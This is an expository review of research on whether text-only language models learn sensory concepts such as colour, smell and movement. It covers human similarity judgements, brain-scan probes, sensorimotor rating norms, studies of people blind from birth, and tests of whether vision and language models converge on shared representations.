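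The image results can't show what text alone can teach either, because Wu and colleagues obtained them from models trained on images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images. The most useful evidence here on learning from text alone comes from Llama 2, which used a single representation of a book across several languages and two tasks. But its inputs and outputs were all words. Testing whether a model's concepts reach beyond text requires an arrangement from another source, such as the order in which sighted people place red, orange and blue.

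## Concepts of colour, smell and movement learned from text

People can arrange things by what they sense, without relying on words. To study these arrangements, researchers can show people photographs and ask which objects are alike, record their brain activity while they look, or ask them to rate how strongly a word brings a smell or a movement to mind. If a text-only model arranges the same things in much the same way, it has learned from writing some of what people can learn with their bodies.

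### A dictionary run backwards

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to name the thing described ("moon"). Each prompt contained a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new description and an arrow. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with definitions and photographs. The main model was a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text.

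The model gave the right word or a listed synonym 79.5 per cent of the time with one example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent with 24. A program could match that by searching a dictionary that contained the same definitions, but the model still scored 83.0 per cent on descriptions that GPT-3.5 had reworded. It also scored 77.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the words of each description, so much of the task must depend on which words occur rather than on their order. A program using static word vectors could attempt the task without word order, but the researchers compared the model with such vectors only in later tests.

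The researchers also gave the model a misleading example, which paired the description in question with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example in the prompt, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples about other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word, whereas a program that looked up the description in the prompt would have kept copying the wrong label. The smaller Llama 3 8B did much worse.

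To find out how the model arranges objects, Xu and colleagues recorded its representation at the last arrow, after it had read the description but before it wrote the word. They calculated how similar the representations of every two objects were and put the results in a table. They then compared tables from different prompts by measuring how well their rankings of the pairs agreed. The table from prompts with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table from prompts with 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation with the 120-example table was 0.97. With enough examples, the arrangement therefore hardly depended on which ones the prompt contained.

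### Lemons and tennis balls

The researchers compared this arrangement with the choices of people who saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. For the model, they paired the two objects with the most similar representations and counted the third as the odd one out. Given a lemon, an orange and a tennis ball, someone grouping by kind will leave out the ball, but someone grouping by colour may pair it with the lemon.

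The table also gives results for SimLex-999 and for sorting objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food. SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association (coffee and cups are associated but not similar). FastText is a collection of static word vectors. The sense vectors, built from static vectors and WordNet, have a separate entry for each meaning of a word.

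| Source of the vectors | SimLex-999, correlation | Odd one out | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.46 | 43.5% | 77.9% |
| Sense vectors | 0.51 | 49.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 52.4% | 90.6% |

Guessing would pick the same odd one out as a person 33.3 per cent of the time. Because people often disagree, Xu and colleagues estimated that even the best possible predictor would be right only 67.7 per cent of the time. Llama scored 56 per cent of the way from the first figure to the second, compared with 30 per cent for FastText and 48 per cent for the sense vectors. On this test, a corpus combined with a reference work came close to the language model. The model's lead was much larger on SimLex-999, where static vectors tend not to distinguish things that are alike from things that merely go together.

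Llama failed most often when people had chosen by colour. Of the 66 characteristics the researchers already used to explain people's choices, the seven with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white. Texture came next, followed by shape. When the researchers predicted the 66 characteristics from the model's representations, they did best with general ones, such as whether something was an animal or a food, and worst with colours. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had reported much the same for 15 other models. Probes could detect an object's category and facts such as whether it lives under water more easily than its visual features.

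The colour gap doesn't show that Llama doesn't know lemons are yellow. The test uses a single fixed representation of each object, and colour may carry little weight in it, whereas people can attend to whatever stands out in the three photographs. The representations fitted human judgements better when the prompt made one feature relevant. To rank animals by size, the researchers gave the model a whale and an ant as examples of the two extremes and calculated a direction from their representations:

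*size* = *h*(whale) − *h*(ant).

They then ranked the other animals by how far their representations lay in that direction. Over 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by speed or clothing by age, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, or 0.80 without the two extremes. Llama did better than the static vectors on most combinations, but it had an advantage because the directions for the static vectors came from pairs of opposites such as "big" and "small", with no examples of the largest and smallest animals.

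### Brain activity while looking at pictures

Xu and colleagues also used brain scans from three people who had looked at 8,740 photographs of 720 objects over 12 sessions. For each small brain region, they trained a linear probe to predict its activity from the model's representation of the object's description, and tested it on objects left out of training. The predictions were better than chance in much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. They also worked to some extent in V1, one of the first cortical areas to process visual input.

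Static vectors can predict some of this activity too, so the researchers calculated what the model added:

*R*²(model only) = *R*²(model and static vectors) − *R*²(static vectors).

The model explained considerably more of the activity across the visual system than FastText did, and adding FastText to the model explained little more. Vectors based on people's own odd-one-out choices did better than the model in the early visual areas V1 and V2. The model's representations again captured colour worst, and the information they missed corresponded to activity in these early areas.

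A model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. Pictures of animals and pictures of tools produce different activity, so any vectors that separate animals from tools will predict some of that activity. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) cites work by Conwell and colleagues in which language models also predicted visual responses in other primates. Those animals have no language, so the match must come from regularities in the things pictured, not from a shared way of processing words.

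### Ratings of smell and movement

Another way to compare a model with people is to ask both to rate words. Xu, Peng and colleagues did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). They took the human ratings from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster norms (about 3,500 people). The Lancaster norms cover 11 kinds of bodily experience: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, sensations inside the body, and movement of the hands or arms, feet or legs, mouth or throat, head, and torso. The other ratings included how pleasant, exciting, large, masculine or concrete a thing is, and how easily people can picture it.

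The researchers compared individual ratings as well as whole profiles. In a summary, Hong Kong Polytechnic University illustrates the comparison of profiles with the example of pasta and roses, which may get similar ratings for smell, although pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste. In both comparisons, the models agreed with people most on features that did not involve the senses or movement, less on the senses and least on movement.

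Human disagreement may account for part of this order. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected the same 11 kinds of rating for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at an average of 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for movement. If people disagree about how much a word involves the torso, a model's ratings can't closely match all of theirs. Ratings of single words also don't show which meaning the rater had in mind. A wooden table and a data table involve very different experiences, and Trott and Bergen found that ratings without a sentence tend to reflect the more common meaning.

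To find out what pictures contribute, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, with two that had also learned from images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Pavlick had argued that there is little reason to think grounding matters if it makes no measurable difference to a model's representations. It did make a difference to the ratings, since the models trained on images agreed better with people. They were also newer models, and the researchers could not change the images while leaving everything else the same. According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi, however, the improvement was clearest in ratings connected with vision, particularly how concrete a thing is and how easily people can picture it. General progress would not obviously produce that pattern. (The study counted both of these ratings among the features that did not involve the senses, although they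 plainly have something to do with sight.)

### The senses in word statistics

Text carries a good deal of information about the senses. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with the positions of the colours in a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The two matched better than expected by chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Ciaccio and Rinaldi cite later work in which models reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives. A model can learn such things from writers who call orange a reddish yellow or compare crimson with blood, and from web pages that give colours as numerical codes.

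Static word vectors also contain some of this information. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained programs to predict the 11 Lancaster ratings of a word from its vector. They used 34,110 words and phrases and kept 15 per cent for the final test. One program simply found the five rated words with the most similar vectors and averaged their ratings, giving more weight to closer words.

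| Source of the vectors | Always guessing the average | Five nearest words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| GloVe | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| BERT | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The figures are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale, from 0 to 5, guessing the average gives a typical error of 0.84 points, and the lookup with Word2Vec reduces it to 0.61. Word2Vec and GloVe are static vectors, and the language model BERT did no better than Word2Vec. The researchers gave BERT each word without a sentence, so it couldn't use context, which is its main advantage. The corpus baseline for sensory ratings is therefore high.

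Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors for taste and smell and concluded that word statistics capture these senses well. A Chinese study suggests that the errors may instead be small because most words have low ratings for both senses. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected the 11 ratings from Mandarin speakers and predicted them from static vectors with the kind of linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used for latitude. More than 80 per cent of the words were rated below 1 out of 5 for taste and for smell. A program can get a small average error on such a list by rating nearly every word close to zero, even if it can't tell which foods taste strongest. When Chen and colleagues compared the order of the words instead, taste had the lowest correlation, 0.39, and vision the highest, 0.78.

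Their two examples show the same tendency to play safe.

| Word | Rating | People | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | taste | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Breakfast | smell | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Breakfast | sight | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Longing | sensations inside the body | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Longing | taste | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Across all 11 ratings, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average. The new human ratings also correlated at 0.62 on average with ratings that a different group of Chinese speakers gave in an earlier study. The earlier study covered only 664 nouns, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that word vectors predict one group's ratings about as well as another group's ratings do.

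The programs that worked from word vectors had a great deal of help from the thousands of human ratings they trained on, which helps reconcile this result with the finding that language models do poorly on the senses. To predict the taste of limes, such a program needs only the closeness of "lime" to "lemon" and people's ratings of lemons. A language model that has to produce its own ratings must have learned what the scale means and how people use it. Trott and Bergen also cite evidence that further training on human ratings improves language models. That training could teach a model something about smells or only how people use the scale, and we can't tell which from better ratings alone.

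Gupta and colleagues found that even a word's spelling can suggest a sense. They generated nonsense words, used BERT's vectors to predict how strongly each would be associated with particular senses and parts of the body, and asked 281 students which words went best with each. One such word, "crilollering", had the highest possible predicted rating for hearing. The students' choices followed the predictions for six of the 11 senses and body parts, most closely for sensations inside the body, with a correlation of 0.73, but not reliably for smell or touch. Because the words were invented, both the students and the program must have relied on similarities to real words.

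### What people list and what models list

People often draw on experience to explain an abstract word. Asked about art, someone might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 language models say what came to mind for such words, following the instructions of two earlier studies with people. They sorted the answers into categories, which for the first study were the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words.

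For each category, they measured whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the models. In a rating test, models and people also scored 751 nouns on 14 scales for how strongly they related each noun to colour, touch, emotion and so on. The table gives average correlations.

| Task | Words | Best model and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, first study | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
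| Listing, second study | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating | 751 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the listing tasks, models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were reliably closer to people at rating but not at listing. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images, so giving a model pictures does not close the gap in listing. Training models to be assistants may contribute to this gap. A model that has learned to give helpful explanations might offer a near-synonym of "adventure" where a person would mention being afraid.

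A rating therefore mainly tests what a model says when somebody names the scale. A high score can overstate what the model represents, because the model can repeat text that describes lemons as sour. The rating collections are also public, so a model may have been trained on the answers it is supposed to work out. Chen and colleagues chose static vectors over a large language model partly to avoid that problem.

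A low score can also understate what the model represents. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two of Google's Gemma 3 models using the kind of features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude. The models' own ratings for the senses scored far below the human ceiling, but some internal features followed the human ratings fairly well. For most of the 14 scales, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with people's ratings. When the researchers strengthened a social feature in the smaller model, the model listed more social properties. Strengthening a sensory feature had a similar but weaker effect. They treat this as a check that they had labelled the features correctly, and note that some features also responded to unrelated words.

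A stronger test, similar to moving Madrid north, would change a model's representation of a lemon from sour to sweet. It would then check whether the model predicts that someone who bites into a lemon won't wince and that lemonade needs less sugar.

### People blind from birth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare their model's difficulty with colour to earlier findings about people born blind, who also learn about colour without seeing it. In 2019 Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed fairly well about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. Yet colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words, so if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others had told them, colour should have been among the things they knew best.

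The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Anyone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak, but not that it is pink. Llama's errors show a similar pattern, because its representations reflect an object's kind better than its colour. However, the blind participants disagreed with sighted people about which animals share a colour. Llama 3's corpus almost certainly mentions pink flamingos many times, so the model's errors may come from giving colour too little weight.

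People born blind have concepts of lemons and flamingos and can use colour words sensibly, so a model's failure to match sighted people on colour does not prove that it lacks these concepts. But blind people's knowledge of colour does not show that text alone is enough. A person who has never seen a lemon may have held, smelled and tasted one, and brings that experience to every description of its colour. In Harnad's terms, such a person has already connected many words, such as "sour", "smooth" and "heavy", to things through the other senses, and can learn "yellow" partly from definitions that use those words. A text-only model has to learn all of these words from text.

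The comparison would be more useful if blind people, sighted people and a text-only model answered the same questions. An experimenter could describe three objects and ask which is the odd one out, first without further instructions and then by colour alone. If the model resembled the sighted group only when asked about colour, it would have the information about colour but not normally use it to compare objects. If it resembled the blind group both times, that would suggest some facts about colour are hard to learn from language, however much the learner has read.

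## Whether text models and vision models arrange things alike

If a vision model trained only on photographs places pictures of lemons close to pictures of limes, and a text-only model places descriptions of the two fruits close together, neither arrangement can have come from the other model. Comparing the two models is therefore another way to test whether text teaches a model anything about the visible world, and it requires no human ratings or brain scans.

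Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation of the world as they grow larger and learn to do more. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall; in the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when researchers could see that bigger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks but didn't know why.

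### Why the arrangements might converge

Fewer representations are good for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that learn many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones. Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events. Every kind of sensor records each event in its own way and loses nothing. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. For such a network, the best measure of how similar *a* and *b* are is, apart from a constant,

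*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

Suppose lemons appear near teacups eight times as often as they would by chance. The value is then log 8 whether the network learns from photographs or from sentences, because both record the same events. To test this on real data, the researchers arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs. The arrangement roughly matched both the one language models learn from text and the one people perceive.

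The formula needs only counts of which things occur together, and static word vectors summarise such counts too. The corpus baseline may therefore already contain some of the agreement between pictures and text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the Platonic part of the claim, arguing that a table of statistics about events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Models can arrange things alike without all approaching a picture of reality.

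Real sensors also lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a caption cannot convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, nor can a photograph express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their data overlap.

### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model's vectors and a language model's vectors have different lengths, and their numbers mean different things, so nobody can compare them directly. Researchers instead take a collection of pictures with captions and check whether the same items are close together in both models. For each item, they list the *k* items with the most similar pictures and the *k* items with the most similar captions, then count how many appear in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share:

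*s* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*.

Here *n* is the number of items, *A*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of item *i* in the vision model, and *B*(*i*) is the set in the language model. In an invented example with five items and two neighbours each, the vision model matches items mostly by colour and shape, and the language model mostly by the kind of thing the caption describes.

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in both |
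|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, banana | orange, banana | 1/2 |
| Orange | basketball, lemon | lemon, banana | 1/2 |
| Banana | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, orange | 1/2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, basketball | basketball, lemon | 2/2 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 2/2 |

The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.7, only 0.2 above the chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5. Chance is this high because each item has only four possible neighbours, so two lists of two picked at random would share one item on average.

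Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from WIT, a Wikipedia collection, so the score expected by chance was 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that agreed more with those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning the two lists of ten shared 1.6 items on average. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained. In another collection, more detailed captions raised the score.

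### Correcting for size

Large models can get high similarity scores just by being large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once, including those far apart. When vectors are long and the collection is small, CKA gives a positive score even to two sets of random vectors, and larger models tend to have longer vectors. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. Comparing a 24-layer vision model with a 32-layer language model gives 768 chances, and comparing it with an 80-layer one gives 1,920.

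To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so that pictures lose their own captions, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they know what scores unrelated data can produce. They take as a threshold τ the score that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and calculate

*s*(calibrated) = max[(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

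If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They overstate the result a little when they say the CKA trend disappears, since a correlation of 0.45 remains, but much of the evidence for agreement on the overall arrangement did come from the size of the models.

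### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The agreement on neighbours has a different weakness, which also appears in the five-item example. In the language model, the lemon is a neighbour of the tennis ball only because the collection contains no other small ball. If we add a cricket ball and a lime, the tennis ball's nearest captions become those of the basketball and the cricket ball, while its nearest pictures become those of the lemon and the lime. The two lists now have nothing in common, although neither model has changed.

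In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens on a large scale. They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images alone, with OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Pictures with captions | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
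|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, both models find closer matches, but often different ones. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car in any pose. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is below one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at any level of detail, whereas these share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours. Scores fell less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

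The score for pictures and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one hundredth of its size. Among 15 million items, each list has 150,000 neighbours, and two lists can agree if both models group cars with cars and bridges with bridges. The original study used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about one hundredth. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that it measured agreement about broad categories, and that the agreement which survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is of the same kind. They compare the models to animals with different senses, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, so their worlds overlap only in part.

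Short captions seem to explain only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. A language model can't reflect a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it, so Koepke and colleagues tested longer captions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words, ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model, and correlated the rankings. Longer captions increased agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words and then stopped helping. The agreement between vision and language models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models.

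Other results from this experiment fit their conclusion less well. When they ranked items only within a single category, agreement between text and vision models rose to 77–85 per cent of the agreement among vision models. For the averages of whole categories, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the models agree about as well on the order within categories as on the order of the categories. The evidence that the models share only coarse structure comes mainly from the neighbour counts in the large collections.

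### Whether stronger language models still gain

If models are converging, better language models should keep moving closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict stronger models' similarity to vision models from their results on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. For all four tests, the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average, with *R*² between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models' similarity to vision models had levelled off. When they measured ability by how well models predicted Wikipedia text or chose sensible endings for short passages, the old trend partly continued, with *R*² of 0.49 and 0.30.

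Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were responsible, because those in WIT are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several collections, and correlated the models' neighbour scores with their accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

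| Collection | Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | short, written by a model | 0.26 |
| WIT | short, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, shortened | cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| DOCCI | long, written by people to describe the picture | 0.66 |

The trend therefore continues for newer models when the captions describe what is in the picture, and most of it remains when those captions are short. But with only 21 models, the usual formula gives wide 95 per cent confidence intervals, from about 0.03 to 0.74 for the WIT correlation and from about 0.32 to 0.85 for the DOCCI one, so the difference between the two could be partly due to chance. The trend also varies with the ability tested. Herbst and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.73, with scores on a science exam, but no significant correlation with success at school mathematics problems,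 which depend less on knowing what things are like.

Good captions also raised the scores. On DOCCI and on COCO, another collection with captions written by people, the best pairs of a vision model and a text model scored above 0.3. That is higher than the score for CLIP, an OpenAI system trained to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found between two vision models or two language models. Most of the agreement was in the later layers, but it never peaked in the final layer. On WIT, about 100 dimensions were enough to produce the agreement, although the representations had between 1,536 and 5,120.

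This answers only part of the challenge. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items throughout, so their results bear on whether the trend has levelled off but don't show that the models would agree on close neighbours among millions of well-captioned pictures.

### Two descriptions of one scene

Predicting the next word may be a poor way to learn what text and pictures have in common. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue this in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, using a different kind of network, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is trained to give two views of the same thing nearly the same vector. It also has to keep the vectors of the whole collection spread out, since otherwise it could succeed by giving everything the same vector.

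Their main theorem describes when separately trained JEPAs must agree. Let *z* be a state of the world and *g*ₘ(*z*) the way it appears in medium *m*, such as a photograph or a caption. Suppose that no two states look the same in any medium, that training pairs up the same states equally often in each, and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. Then any network *f*ₘ that has reached the best solution satisfies

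*f*ₘ(*g*ₘ(*z*)) = *Q*ₘ *h*(*z*),

where *h* is the same for every medium and *Q*ₘ is a rotation. The proof is short. Changing from photographs to captions only relabels the states, so both networks are solving the same problem and must find the same solution. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so their neighbour score would be 1.

Real captions break the first condition, because thousands of different scenes fit "a dog on a beach". The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary language models. For these, Balestriero and LeCun argue less formally that next-word prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. Both parts share a subject and an author's style, so the model uses some of its representation for style, which has no counterpart in a vision model. Two people describing one photograph write about the same scene in different styles. Training on such descriptions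 should therefore produce closer agreement with vision models, which Balestriero and LeCun treat as a prediction to test.

Researchers trained the same small network in three ways on texts attached to 940 million web images and compared it with much larger language models on the original 1,024 items.

| Text model | Parameters | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
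| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, two altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |

A JEPA that learned from different texts about the same image reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-word prediction needed 900 million, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. The top score in the table is an average of three training runs. A fourth, with a different setting, reached only 0.121, and the average of all four is 0.168. (The winning kind of JEPA also did better than language models of up to 8 billion parameters at classifying pictures after a match made without paired examples.)

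Balestriero and LeCun also looked for a formula to predict the effect of more data. They measured *R*, the share of pictures for which the right caption came first after a program had rotated the vision model's vectors to fit the text model's:

*R* = *a* + *d* log *M* + *b* log(1 + *q*^α *M*^β *N*^γ / *c*).

*M* is the number of training samples, *N* is the number of different images, and *q* is the fraction of samples that pair different texts about one image. The other letters are constants fitted to earlier runs. When *q* is zero, the last term vanishes, leaving only the slow gain from more training. The formula predicted the results of 85 new runs with a typical error of 0.0093, about the difference between two runs with the same settings. It failed on much longer runs. At 320 million samples, all pairing different texts, it predicted a score of 0.455, but the network scored 0.418.

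The winning network never processed an image, but its training used information that came from images. Somebody had to group the texts by picture, so the network could learn from the grouping which sentences describe the same scene. An ordinary corpus rarely makes this explicit. An image-captioning model had also written two of the three texts for each picture. The comparison is therefore good evidence about training methods and weaker evidence about what a person, or an octopus, could learn from text not sorted this way. The grouping doesn't help every method, though. In a smaller experiment, a next-word model scored 0.043 when trained on pairs of captions of the same photograph and 0.042 without the pairs, while the JEPA scored 0.062.

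### Asking a model to see or hear

How closely a language model agrees with a vision model also depends on what the language model is prompted to do. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models trained only on text and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The models then wrote 128 tokens. The researchers averaged each model's internal representations over those tokens and compared the result with representations from DINOv2 for pictures and from an audio model for sounds.

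Having the model write a continuation raised the neighbour score even without mention of the senses. Telling the largest model to see raised its agreement with the vision model further and lowered its agreement with the audio model. Telling it to hear had the opposite effect. Neither instruction helped when the researchers used the representation of the caption alone, before the model had written anything.

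One caption was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model described it as a local delicacy and wrote where people eat it. The caption's nearest neighbours then included a Thai dish, a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When told to imagine seeing the dish, the model described fried rice, an omelette and a sauce. The caption's neighbours then included filled pancakes and spaghetti with pulled pork, which look more like the dish in the photograph.

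Agreement depends on sensory details that fit the scene. It fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the sensory words in the model's text with neutral ones, and also when they added ten random visual words to each caption. The cue also slightly improved a model's accuracy in answering questions about pictures from captions alone, from 64.78 to 67.14 per cent.

The word "perceive" in the title is too strong, because the model received no picture or sound. It recalled from its training that this dish comes with an omelette and wrote that down, and its representations then reflected the longer description. A program that looked up the dish in an encyclopedia and added the article's description to the caption might improve the match in a similar way. The model's advantage is that it can select what to recall, even for a scene that has no encyclopedia entry.

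### What agreement leaves open

All these comparisons depend on captions, usually written by someone who had seen the picture or by a model trained on pictures. Whoever captions a photo of a bridge has already recognised the bridge and decided that it matters more than the clouds. Any method that compares words will probably place two captions containing "bridge" close together, and their pictures will probably be close together too. Averaging the static word vectors in each caption would show how much of the score comes from this word overlap alone. Herbst and colleagues instead compared their results with randomly initialised networks, which are much easier to beat. On DOCCI, scores rose steadily with better language models even though every model was given the same captions. This suggests that word overlap isn't the whole explanation.

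*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and calls for a test based on what a representation does in a task. Shuffling the captions rules out agreement that would arise between unrelated data, but it can't show that either model uses the shared arrangement. Claude, for example, didn't use its representation of "Spanish" to write Spanish. Models can also behave similarly when their internal representations don't match, as in two 2025 studies that Koepke and colleagues cite.

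A program outside the models can use the structure they share. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) took separately trained vision and language models and used a set of examples to find a rotation for each that fitted its vectors into a common space. For new examples, the closeness of a picture's vector to a caption's then followed people's judgements of how well the two went together, and the results came near those of models trained on pairs of pictures and captions. Among vision models, agreement was greatest for typical, uncluttered pictures and least for ambiguous ones. The researchers' program found the rotations and compared the vectors, and the language models never received a vector from a picture, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have done with one.

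## Adding images to a model trained only on text

Researchers can find out what a text-only model does with a vector from a picture by giving it one. An image encoder first turns the picture into a set of vectors. An adapter, which is a small trained network, converts these to the length that the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them together with a question as if they were extra words. If *E* is the encoder, *P* the adapter and *f* the language model, the probability of an answer to the question *q* about the picture *x* is

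*p*(answer | *x*, *q*) = *f*(answer | *P*(*E*(*x*)), *q*).

In the most useful experiments, the language model is frozen (training leaves its weights unchanged), so everything it contributes to an answer comes from text. This is the closest thing to giving the octopus eyes and showing it a coconut. But it is hard to tell how much the language model contributes, because the encoder and the adapter have also learned things, and because anyone could guess the answers to many questions about pictures without looking.

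### Frozen

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) described an early system of this kind, called Frozen, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. Its language model had 7 billion parameters and had learned only from web text. They trained an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder turned each picture into two vectors the size of word vectors. The language model then calculated how probable the caption was after those vectors, and training adjusted the encoder to make the caption more probable.

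They then asked the system questions about pictures, although they had trained it only on captions. They also trained another copy with every picture blacked out, as a blind control to show how well the system does without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| System | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 38.2 |
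| Pictures blacked out | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Language model's weights also trained | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch on captions | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of Frozen's score did not depend on the pictures, which added 3.3 percentage points without examples and 4.9 with four examples. The system trained only on captions could not answer questions at all, so Frozen's ability to answer them came from its language model's earlier training on text.

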